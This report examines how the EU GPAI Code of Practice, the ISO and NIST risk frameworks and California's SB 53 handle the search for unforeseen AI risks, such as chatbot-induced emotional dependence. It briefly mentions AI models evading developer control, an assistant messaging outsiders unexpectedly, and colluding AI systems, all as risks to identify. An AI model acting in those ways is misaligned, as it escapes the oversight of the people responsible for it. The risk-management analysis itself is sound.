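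The second exception will probably matter most for unlisted risks. An evaluator needs both significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and few people can have both when the risk is new. The drawback is that signatories could get outside help mostly with the risks that are already best understood. The AI Office has held a workshop on what external evaluators need, and presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

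Signatories have a lot of freedom even in how they handle the risks the Code specifies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Developers have worked on biological risk for years. Companies assessing emotional dependence would have less shared practice to follow, so their results might be even harder to compare.

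### When the process starts again

Signatories must complete the full process, including identification, before they place a model on the market. They must repeat it when they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives examples, including new capabilities, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If signatories cause the change deliberately, for instance by giving the model a new tool, they must finish the new assessment before they release the change.

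Signatories must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment that can reuse earlier work if it is still appropriate. They can skip the update if the model has not changed in relevant ways, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

Under these rules, a developer that has ruled out emotional dependence as a risk may have to reconsider it later. Suppose the developer judged the risk too small because few people used its model for companionship. If a popular companion app then adopted the model, the developer would have to reassess the risk, even if the model itself had not changed. It would also have to do so if new research suggested that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

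If the developer learned that its model had contributed to a user's death, it would normally have to send the AI Office an initial report within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to somebody's mental health. Signatories have to consider incidents when they compile their candidate risks, so the report would also inform the next round of risk identification. This safeguard is valuable, but it works only after somebody has been hurt.

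### Open-ended testing and the gap in the text

Under Commitment 3, signatories analyse risks that they have already identified. Measure 3.2, which is part of this commitment, requires evaluations to include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Such testing might reveal unlisted risks, but a signatory that has not yet thought of emotional dependence, for example, would have no reason under this measure to test for it.

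Official guidance could resolve this, but it seems sparse so far. The European Commission says signatories have established a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use of models could support monitoring and assessment of systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information would help with a risk like emotional dependence, which is hard to see before release, but it doesn't settle what signatories must test beforehand.

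The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed interpretation of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. There appears to be no comparable report on Commitment 2. However, anyone can interpret Measure 3.2 using the usual methods described in the Commission's report, which are to look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the text.

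The ordinary meaning favours a narrow duty. The measure describes open-ended testing as a way "to improve the understanding of the systemic risk", which implies that the signatory has a particular risk in mind. The testing is open-ended only about how that risk might arise. Signatories may have to repeat the five elements of analysis, which Commitment 3 says "may need to be implemented recursively", but identification is not one of those elements.

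The surrounding provisions are more helpful. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider relevant information about their model when they compile candidate risks, and that surely includes surprising test results. Suppose evaluators are testing for harmful manipulation, one of the specified risks, and notice that the model pleads with users not to leave. The developer could not reasonably finish its list of systemic risks while ignoring what its evaluators saw. The break-in at Hugging Face was a more dramatic case of a test for one risk revealing another.

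The Code also allows signatories to test earlier. Its glossary describes model evaluation as a technique that "can be used in all stages of systemic risk assessment", and identification is one of those stages. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and broaden or deepen their assessment in response to the results. A signatory could therefore explore a model freely before settling on a list of risks, and use what it found to compile the candidate risks.

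It is less clear whether the Code requires a signatory to test a model broadly before deciding which risks are systemic. Under the recital on interpretation, signatories read the Code in light of its aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a search that relied only on published literature would be a poor way to find unexpected behaviour in a new model. This is a strong reason for a careful developer to test broadly, but a weaker reason to think the Code requires it, because the glossary says evaluations "can" be used at this stage and Measure 2.1 does not mention them by name.

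The links between the steps should therefore ensure that a signatory acts on an unlisted risk once a test has revealed it, but they do not ensure that anyone runs a test likely to reveal it. A developer that identified only the four specified risks would do its open-ended testing around those four. It might well find emotional dependence, which is close to manipulation, but it would be much less likely to find concentration of power, which tests for the specified risks barely cover.

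The AI Office could narrow the gap without changing the Code by stating that it expects signatories to do some broad testing before they complete their lists. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In a request about risk identification, it could ask which tests a developer ran before deciding what to test for.

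## How ISO standards and the NIST framework treat unforeseen risks

Companies had procedures for finding risks long before the Code existed, and many follow ISO 31000. A developer that already follows it might hope that this satisfies the Code, particularly because the steps have almost the same names. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives similar guidance in the United States. All three are voluntary and give some attention to unforeseen risks.

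### ISO 31000

Clause 6.4.2 of ISO 31000, on risk identification, is less than a page long. According to BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British edition of the standard, the purpose of risk identification is to find risks that "might help or prevent an organization achieving its objectives". The clause lists eleven factors to consider rather than specific risks. Several are suited to looking for unforeseen risks, including indicators of emerging risks, limitations of knowledge, and the "biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved". Under the clause, organisations should also identify risks whose sources they do not control. For a model developer, those sources would include the apps its customers build.

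The word "objectives" is the main limit on the search, because each organisation chooses its own. A developer that aims to protect the public will treat harm to the public as a risk in itself, while one that aims only at growth and a good reputation will treat it as a risk only if it could lead to lawsuits or bad press. The second developer could even record emotional dependence on a chatbot as an opportunity, since dependent users rarely cancel their subscriptions. That would be a cynical reading, and other parts of the standard count against it. For example, organisations should consult appropriate stakeholders at every step, and the definition of a stakeholder includes people affected by a decision, although the organisation decides which stakeholders are appropriate.

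The developer also decides the scope of the search beforehand, including any "specific inclusions and exclusions", so it could leave out mental health before anyone had looked for risks there. Under the standard, the people analysing risks should document these exclusions and report them to decision makers. But those decision makers are the company's own managers, and a regulator may never see the record.

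The guidance in ISO 31000 uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO's drafting rules, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the catalogue entry for ISO 31000, explains that it cannot be used for certification, though auditors can compare a company's practice with it. A company therefore cannot lose certification under ISO 31000 for identifying risks poorly.

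ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in 2023, and it remains current. A third edition is in development, and ISO closed the comment period on a committee draft on 1 March 2026. The Japanese Standards Association (2025) lists a companion document from 2023, ISO/TS 31050, on managing emerging risks. It is separate guidance, so a company can follow ISO 31000 without reading it.

### The version for AI

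ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission, keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds comments about AI. Many clauses only confirm that the general guidance applies. Under the standard's new guidance on unforeseen risks, as given in the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), organisations should set up structures to identify emerging risks, uses and actors related to AI. They should also take into account that historical information may be limited and that AI may affect people who were not considered at first.

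The standard mentions "previously unknown risks" in its guidance on the principle of continual improvement, which says organisations should monitor research and the lessons others have learned. This is sensible, but it seems better suited to learning about a risk soon after someone else has encountered it than to finding it first.

Two annexes help people start a search. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists their contents:

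- Annex A gives eleven objectives: accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability.
- Annex B gives seven kinds of risk source: a complex environment, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware, the system's life cycle, and the readiness of the technology.

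A team could pair each objective with each risk source and work through the 77 combinations. Pairing safety with level of automation, for instance, would lead the team to consider what happens when a model acts and nobody checks the result. The standard doesn't prescribe this method, and both annexes are "informative", which in ISO's terms means they contain no requirements.

Organisations could easily miss emotional dependence in this exercise. The risk sources mostly concern how a system works and where it operates, and none plainly covers a model's ability to charm or persuade. The main text partly makes up for this because it recommends that organisations also look at how AI interacts with existing patterns in society. Still, the Code's list of risk sources fits a conversational model better because it covers the model's own abilities and behaviour.

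The difference probably reflects the kind of AI the drafters had in mind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, which perform one kind of task. The standard recommends paying particular attention to risk in individual AI projects. This works well for a hospital that installs a program to read X-rays, because the hospital knows who will use it and on whom. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to do this for thousands of projects it will never see.

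The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, without changes, in February 2024. It is still guidance, and following it does not give a developer a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The committee responsible for it has also been preparing a separate risk management standard, prEN 18228, for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The obligations for general-purpose models are different, so prEN 18228 would not determine how widely a signatory of the Code has to search for risks.

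### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve under each. Users may pick the outcomes that suit them, and NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Version 1.0 is still current, although NIST is revising it. A 2024 companion document adds a list of risks from generative AI.

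Organisations identify most risks in the "map" function, and much of the testing under "measure" depends on it. Under MEASURE 2.6, for example, organisations evaluate a system for safety risks "as identified in the map function", so those tests would not cover a risk that the mapping missed.

Other outcomes offer a way around this problem. Under MAP 5.2, the organisation has people and practices for gathering feedback about unanticipated impacts. MEASURE 3.1 is broader. It covers regularly identifying and tracking existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, partly by comparing how a system performs in use with how it was meant to perform, although it sits under a heading about tracking risks that the organisation has already identified. Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations consider how to track risks that current techniques cannot measure well, or for which no metric exists yet. This is useful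 because a new risk often appears before anyone has a test for it, and people can easily assume that an unmeasured risk is not dangerous. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should also document any risks they will not or cannot measure.

Under MANAGE 2.3, organisations follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once somebody has identified it. Preparing these procedures is among the few things that help with an unforeseeable risk. For example, an office assistant built on a model might start sending messages to people outside the company, and nobody knows why. If the company has prepared, its staff know who can switch the feature off, who will warn customers and how to restore normal service, and they can do all this before they understand the cause.

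The NIST outcomes don't specify how much effort is enough. A company could claim to have achieved MEASURE 3.1 with one part-time employee and an inbox for complaints, and the framework has no standard for disputing the claim. The company could also skip the outcome altogether, because the framework is voluntary. NIST is similarly mild when it explains emergent risks, saying that tracking them will enhance an organisation's efforts.

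### How they compare with the Code

| | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the search | The organisation's own plans, and changes in its circumstances | The same, with attention to each stage of an AI system's life | Regular identification, including while the system is in use | The release of a model, reasons to doubt that it is safe, and periodic updates |
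| How open it is | Any risk to the chosen objectives, within the chosen scope | The same, with objectives and risk sources as prompts | Existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | Five broad types of risk, which signatories then narrow with the legal definition of systemic risk |
| Whom to consult | Appropriate stakeholders, at every step | Diverse groups inside and outside the organisation | Outside experts, users and affected communities, as needed | Nobody by name during identification, though information from the AI Office counts; external evaluators later |
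| What to record | The process and its outcomes | The same, plus an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI | Risks and impacts, including risks it does not measure | The identification process, in a Model Report for the AI Office |
| What follows a failure | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty, but a procedure for responding to the new risk | A new assessment, and possible orders or fines under the AI Act |

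The voluntary documents handle consultation better than the Code does. The Code suggests panels and interviews, but a signatory could compile its list of candidate risks without talking to anyone outside the company. ISO 31000 recommends consultation from the start, when an outsider's objection can still change what the team looks for.

The Code carries much stronger consequences for developers than the ISO standards or the NIST framework. The Commission can require a developer to explain how it searched for risks, whereas neither ISO nor NIST supervises the companies that use their guidance. This may explain why the voluntary documents can be so open-ended. Companies will accept a recommendation to look for any risk if nobody can fine them for missing one, but a regulator needs some boundary on the search to show that a developer fell short.

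### California's fixed boundary

California drew its boundary much more tightly. SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

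- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Emotional dependence falls outside this definition however many people it harms, because it builds up over many separate conversations and is not on the list of conduct. Concentration of power mostly falls outside it too. If a developer's researchers found a serious risk of either kind, SB 53 would not require the developer to add it to its framework.

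SB 53 fixes the kinds of harm a developer must consider but leaves open how they might come about. A model might evade control in many ways that nobody has described, so a developer could not responsibly assess that danger with a fixed set of scenarios. Developers know which kinds of risk they must cover and cannot be punished for failing to imagine others. However, legislators would have to notice a new kind of catastrophe and amend the law before developers had to look for it.

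SB 53 also gives the voluntary standards some indirect legal force. A developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, and the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer violates its own framework. If a large developer committed to MEASURE 3.1 in its framework, California might be able to enforce what NIST only suggests. The possible penalty also gives developers a reason to word such commitments vaguely or leave them out.

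### Comparing standards with developers' own frameworks

Developers' frameworks tend to resemble SB 53 more than ISO 31000. In the Oxford-led memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared international standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that the standards set out procedures for finding risks without specifying which ones, while the frameworks typically list specific risks and give little guidance on how to find others.

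Some of the frameworks had criteria for including a risk. OpenAI considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning that the model adds to the existing danger), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria were similar but did not include measurability. Such criteria keep a framework to a manageable length, but they favour dangers that people already study. Nobody may know how to measure a risk that has not yet been described, which is the situation MEASURE 3.2 covers. A gradual harm that can be remedied would also fail OpenAI's test, even if it affected millions of people.

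In the memo, Ziosi and colleagues give Meta some credit for a wider search, because its framework mentioned workshops with outside experts and the use of threat scenarios to identify emerging risks. Several frameworks described their risk assessment as "holistic" without explaining what this involved. The role of red-teaming was also unclear, because companies often cited it as a way to uncover new risks but also used it to test whether their safeguards worked. A team trying to get past a filter for weapons questions may learn nothing about other dangers. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend that future standards require developers to explain what role each technique plays in finding risks and how they account for new risks and uncertainty.

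The companies' frameworks were ahead of the standards in other respects. Some provided for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly address, and some for third-party testing, which those standards rarely include. Companies can also revise their frameworks at any time, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. The current version of ISO 31000 dates from 2018, before chatbots based on large language models were widely available to the public.

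The comparison covers only the published frameworks as they stood in 2025, but the contrast between a procedure and a list does not depend on the details of any one version.

### Events without precedent

ISO/IEC 23894 recommends identifying possible events from sources such as market data, incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts. These sources cover much of what can go wrong in an industry with a long accident record, but frontier AI has a short record and its uses change from month to month. Even a developer that adopted the standards' procedures in full would therefore lack evidence about some risks.

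Databases of AI incidents are less useful than their size suggests. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues explain that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. For example, a subtle error that a thousand companies copy into their software may never be reported, while an embarrassing chatbot answer makes the news within hours. Even a complete database would not include events that have not happened yet.

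The paper's open questions include how developers can systematically identify events "with no historical precedent" and how to identify sources of risk that involve complex interactions or that existing techniques capture poorly. The paper classifies both as cases of poor fit with established risk management, one of its three types of open problem. The other two are a lack of scientific consensus and a failure to put agreed methods into practice.

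This classification matters for judging developers. The paper treats their neglect of deployment choices, such as which tools a model can use, as mainly a failure of practice. A supervisor can fairly criticise a company for that, because the company could do better with existing knowledge. Criticising a company for missing an unprecedented event is harder if the accepted methods are unsuited to finding one. The supervisor can still expect the company to have tried, since some unprecedented events, like the Hugging Face break-in, are foreseeable.

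The paper deliberately offers no solutions and assigns the question about unprecedented events to developers' safety teams, maintainers of incident databases, security experts, foresight researchers, intergovernmental bodies and regulators. With so many groups named, each may wait for the others to act.

### Whether following ISO 31000 would satisfy the Code

Under ISO 31000, risk management should help an organisation to recognise and address all its obligations and voluntary commitments. The Code is such a commitment, so a signatory that followed the standard conscientiously would also carry out the Code's measures. But the content of those measures would come from the Code, just as the content of a company's tax obligations would come from tax law.

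A developer that follows only ISO 31000 might set growth and reputation as its objectives, consult its investors and main customers, and exclude mental health from the scope. It might then search diligently for risks within these limits and record the results. This seems consistent with the letter of the standard. The developer would still fail to comply with the Code, because it never considered mental health, a type of risk that the Code's appendix mentions. It might also not have assessed the four risks that the Code specifies.

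ISO 31000 and the Code also differ on how a developer should treat a risk it has found. ISO 31000's options include buying insurance, retaining the risk by an informed decision, and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Insurance protects the developer's finances but doesn't help a teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer and acceptance from their account of mitigation because these options do not themselves reduce harm. When a systemic risk is unacceptable, the Code requires the developer to act on the risk itself. ISO 31000 also has no specific equivalent of the Code's rules on model evaluations, external evaluators and reports to the AI Office.

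The claim is therefore wrong, and the standards bodies do not make it. BSI warns in the foreword to its edition that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A developer that has not signed the Code would face much the same gaps if it tried to show by other means that it meets the AI Act.

ISO 31000 is still a good starting point. A company that uses it should already have people responsible for risk, a habit of consulting outsiders and a register of the risks it has found. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that such a register also show the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes between versions. That would give a developer much of what it needs to describe its search in a Model Report. Before starting, the developer would have to make preventing harm in the Code's five broad areas an objective in its own right and give up the freedom to exclude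 any of those areas in advance.

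## Risk catalogues as a starting point

Whichever procedure a developer follows, the quickest way for its team to start is to read a catalogue of risks that others have already described. This saves the team from rediscovering known risks, and gaps in the catalogue suggest where to look next. A catalogue limits an open-ended search only if the team considers nothing beyond it.

Some catalogues collect risks that researchers have described, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Others collect events, mostly from the news.

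### Catalogues of described risks

The largest risk catalogue is the AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The team searched for documents proposing a general classification of AI risks, followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Of 17,288 records, 43 qualified, and experts have since suggested another 31. The team copied out each risk as the document presented it, producing 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The fourth version, released in December 2025, added nine of those documents and about 200 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

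These are not 1,725 different risks. A broad category such as "privacy risks" and the narrower risks beneath it count separately, and many documents describe the same danger. To bring some order to them, the team classified the entries in two ways:

- The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.
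- The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot belongs to the subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use". Its place in the causal taxonomy depends on how the dependence arises. If a model happens to make people dependent, the cause is an AI system and the outcome is unintentional. If a company trained the model to keep lonely people talking, the cause is human and arguably intentional. The two cases call for different remedies, so it helps to classify a risk by both subdomain and cause.

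A signatory of the Code might prefer *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, November 2024), which uses the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk. It lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk, drawn from 86 documents selected from 1,781 search results. One source is "algorithmic monoculture", where so many organisations rely on the same model that its failures spread widely. Uuk and colleagues called the taxonomy a first version based on a rapid review. They describe what the literature contains without judging whether any of the risks is plausible.

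None of the 13 categories names emotional dependence. The closest is "irreversible change", which includes lasting damage to human relationships. A signatory that relied on this taxonomy alone because it matched the legal definition could overlook a risk that the MIT repository describes plainly.

The generative AI profile (AI 600-1), the 2024 companion to the NIST framework, is much shorter. It covers 12 broad risks and suggests actions for managing them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it highlights human behaviour as a source of risk, including misuse and unsafe repurposing. A team that has read the MIT repository will probably find few new risks in it, but the suggested actions are useful later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) catalogues both sources of risk in training, deployment and other stages of a model's life, and ways to manage them.

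### Catalogues of events

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Its numbering had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. Volunteers submit the cases, and most do so after seeing a news article, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger and mostly automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm has occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated news. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents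 and hazards.

The OECD's collection is about ten times the size of the other, but its size is a poor guide to how much harm AI causes. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared the two, more than a third of the OECD's entries were hazards, a label the monitor applies loosely. Recent examples include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. Such entries would distort accident statistics, but they are less of a problem in a starting list of risks, where a forecast may point to a harm that has not happened yet.

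### From catalogues to candidate risks

A team can turn these catalogues into a list of candidates for its own model in five steps:

1. Merge the catalogues into one table, keeping the source and original wording of each entry. Incidents go in as examples of a risk, not as separate risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that does some of this work, using language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database under five taxonomies.
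2. Remove duplicates by comparing descriptions, because names can mislead. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.
3. Cross each entry with the new model's capabilities and uses. For the developer of the chatbot with a realistic voice and a long memory, the voice makes impersonation scams easier and the memory holds more private information to leak.
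4. Write an exclusion record for every entry the team drops, with the reason and what would reopen the question. The team might drop "AI trading makes markets volatile" because the chatbot cannot place trades, and note that this changes if a customer connects it to a brokerage account.
5. Look for entries that appear in only one source, and for combinations that appear in none.

The first four steps deal mainly with omitted risks, which somebody has already described. The search becomes open-ended in the fifth.

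A risk that only one source mentions may be one author's idiosyncratic concern, or it may be a real risk that others have not yet noticed. Slattery and colleagues found risks from interacting AI systems, such as collusion or a chain of failures, in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed, but they expect these risks to deserve more attention as AI systems interact more. A team that kept only the most frequently mentioned risks would have dropped them. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues has a category for large-scale harm to animals, but none of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains names it.

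Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when the same people wrote them. Slattery and Uuk each co-wrote both the MIT repository and the systemic risk taxonomy, so a risk that appears in both has more support than if it appeared in only one, but less than if the two were independent.

### How an empty cell raises a question

The MIT taxonomies contain no empty categories, because Slattery and colleagues kept revising them to fit the risks they had collected. A team can find gaps only by crossing one list with another. One useful grid has sources of risk in the rows and affected groups in the columns.

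The rows can come from the 50 sources of risk in the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. The team should work out the columns itself, because the groups the OECD's monitor uses to tag its entries, such as consumers, workers and the general public, are too broad to prompt much thought. Ziosi and colleagues cite a better model, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, whose list of people affected by self-driving cars includes taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers and pedestrians.

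For the companion chatbot, the team might start with users and the people close to them, then ask who has to help when something goes wrong, which suggests adding crisis helplines. Each cell of this small grid holds a harm that the MIT repository or the systemic risk taxonomy describes for that combination, or is left empty if neither describes one.

| Source of risk | Users | People close to users | Crisis helplines and their staff |
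|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to persuade | Emotional dependence | Weaker social ties | Empty |
| Automation bias (trusting AI without checking) | Harm from bad advice in an emergency | Empty | Empty |
| Ability to automate jobs | Empty | Empty | Job losses |
| Centralised platforms used at scale | One fault disrupts every app | Empty | Empty |

Seven of the twelve cells are empty, and filling most of them adds no significant new risk. Under automation bias, a parent might trust the chatbot's advice about a sick baby, but the team can add this to the entry on bad advice in an emergency because the two are so similar. It is hard to think of a serious way that automating jobs would harm people as users of a companion app, so the team can say so in one line.

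The bottom right cell is more useful for finding risks. Suppose that one evening the developer releases an update that makes the model more reserved, and every companion app built on it changes at once. If 1% of the 150,000 users estimated earlier to show signs of heightened attachment called a helpline that night, there would be 1,500 extra calls. Helplines staff for ordinary demand, so other callers, including people who have never used a chatbot, might not get through.

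The MIT repository covers one part of this scenario, emotional dependence, and the systemic risk taxonomy covers the other, platforms that become a single point of failure. But neither the repository's subdomain descriptions nor the taxonomy's categories and sources cover the effect on emergency support when many dependent users lose the same companion at once. The team should still search the repository's 1,725 individual entries before calling the idea new.

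The 1% figure is invented, and the risk may be negligible, but the team has used the grid to find something it can investigate. It can ask helplines how large a surge they could absorb and check whether earlier changes to chatbots led to more calls. If the risk looks real, releasing personality changes to a few users at a time would be an easy precaution.

A full grid takes longer, but the time is still reasonable. Fifty sources and ten groups make 500 cells, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. The result depends heavily on which groups have columns. Without a column for helplines, no cell would have prompted the question, so it helps to ask people outside the company which groups the team has forgotten.

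### What the catalogues leave out

The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered an average of 8 of the 24 risk subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. A developer that relied on one typical framework would therefore miss two thirds of the subdomains, and even the broadest framework would miss four, which is a strong argument for merging several frameworks.

The figures probably understate the gaps. Two frameworks can both count as covering "overreliance and unsafe use" even if one describes emotional dependence and the other describes doctors who trust a faulty diagnosis. Since the researchers built the subdomains from published risks, the comparison also cannot show a risk that every framework missed.

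Their selection rules excluded documents that were not in English and those that dealt with a single category of risk, sector or location. These rules make sense for comparing general frameworks, but a new risk often first appears in a paper about that risk alone. It would then enter the repository only after someone had included it in a broader classification, so a developer should also search recent specialist papers. Uuk and colleagues excluded blogs, newspapers and podcasts, where people may describe a problem before any academic studies it.

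Categories also reflect the interests of the people who devised them. Slattery and colleagues built their domain taxonomy from an earlier one about the risks of language models. When they tried to fit the collected risks into it, the most common risks that didn't fit concerned failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. They added categories for these and acknowledge that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular "lens". A developer that adopts someone else's categories also takes on the interests behind them, and may find it harder to think of risks the categories leave out.

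Besides favouring events that attract attention, incident databases are uneven in their coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study comparing AI incidents with companies' disclosures, warns that these databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. By early 2025, seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the cases in the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes this partly to a deliberate search through local news. Other countries may have just as many unrecorded cases, and a developer could run a similar search in places where its model is popular.

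Public attention also shifts. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are receiving a smaller share of coverage. This does not necessarily mean that the harm is declining, since journalists may have turned to other topics.

Gradual harm is the hardest to find in these databases. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks are usually cumulative, and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. If a man slowly stops seeing his friends because of a companion app, that is not an incident, and it would probably be recorded only if he came to serious harm and a journalist connected it with the app. Incident databases are therefore a poor guide to many of the risks that signatories should look for under the Code.

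### Why a developer should read them anyway

Although catalogues contain only known risks, a developer has reason to read them before its staff experiment with the model. A team that hasn't covered the known literature cannot tell which of its findings are new, so it has no basis for claiming to search beyond that literature. It might spend a month discovering emotional dependence and never reach the question about helplines. Reading is also the easiest part of the search, so a developer that skipped it would struggle to persuade anyone that it had done the harder parts well.

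A supervisor can check this without much expertise, for example by picking ten of the MIT repository's subdomains at random and asking the developer for a candidate risk or an exclusion record for each. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. That seems a reasonable minimum for known risks, but a developer could meet it without looking for any other risks. The supervisor should also ask which candidates came from outside the catalogues, and how the team found them.

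## Asking experts and scanning for early signs

People who know things the developer's staff do not can suggest ideas such as giving helplines a column in the grid, which is presumably why the Code suggests expert panels and participatory methods. Ideas can also come from studying how a product works and where control over it might fail. Other industries have used both approaches for decades, but mostly on problems they already knew something about. A developer that borrows these methods should therefore check whether they identify new hazards or mainly sort familiar ones.

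### Private answers first

In the Delphi method, a coordinator sends a group of experts the same questions, and they answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator then circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. The process usually takes two or three rounds. Anonymity removes some of the pressure people feel in open meetings, where they tend to defer to the most senior person or to whoever spoke first.

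The IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps. Suppose the question is how many extra calls helplines would get on the night a companion app changed its personality:

1. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
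2. The coordinator shows everyone the answers under codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why they differ.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The coordinator averages the second estimates.

The order of the questions matters because experts who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it, staying too close to it when they consider the extremes. Background information can have the same effect, so Hemming and colleagues recommend holding it back until after the first round. Experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they don't have to agree at the end.

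In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate was high enough to raise the group's average to 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

### Estimating a risk and naming one

The starfish exercise went well because the outlier was wrong. But when a group is trying to name hazards, the outlier may have noticed one that everyone else missed. If nineteen experts list cyberattacks and biological weapons and the twentieth mentions helplines, any procedure that keeps only what most people said will drop helplines.

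Checking how well a group has named hazards is also much harder than checking its estimates. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the method in which 76 participants answered questions about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The test was possible because each question would eventually have an answer, but nobody can set a similar test for the hazards a group failed to mention.

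Elicitation can still identify hazards if the coordinator lets participants supply the questions. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants first submitted their own issues, then scored everyone's issues privately, discussed them and scored them again. Apart from the first step, the process largely followed the IDEA protocol.

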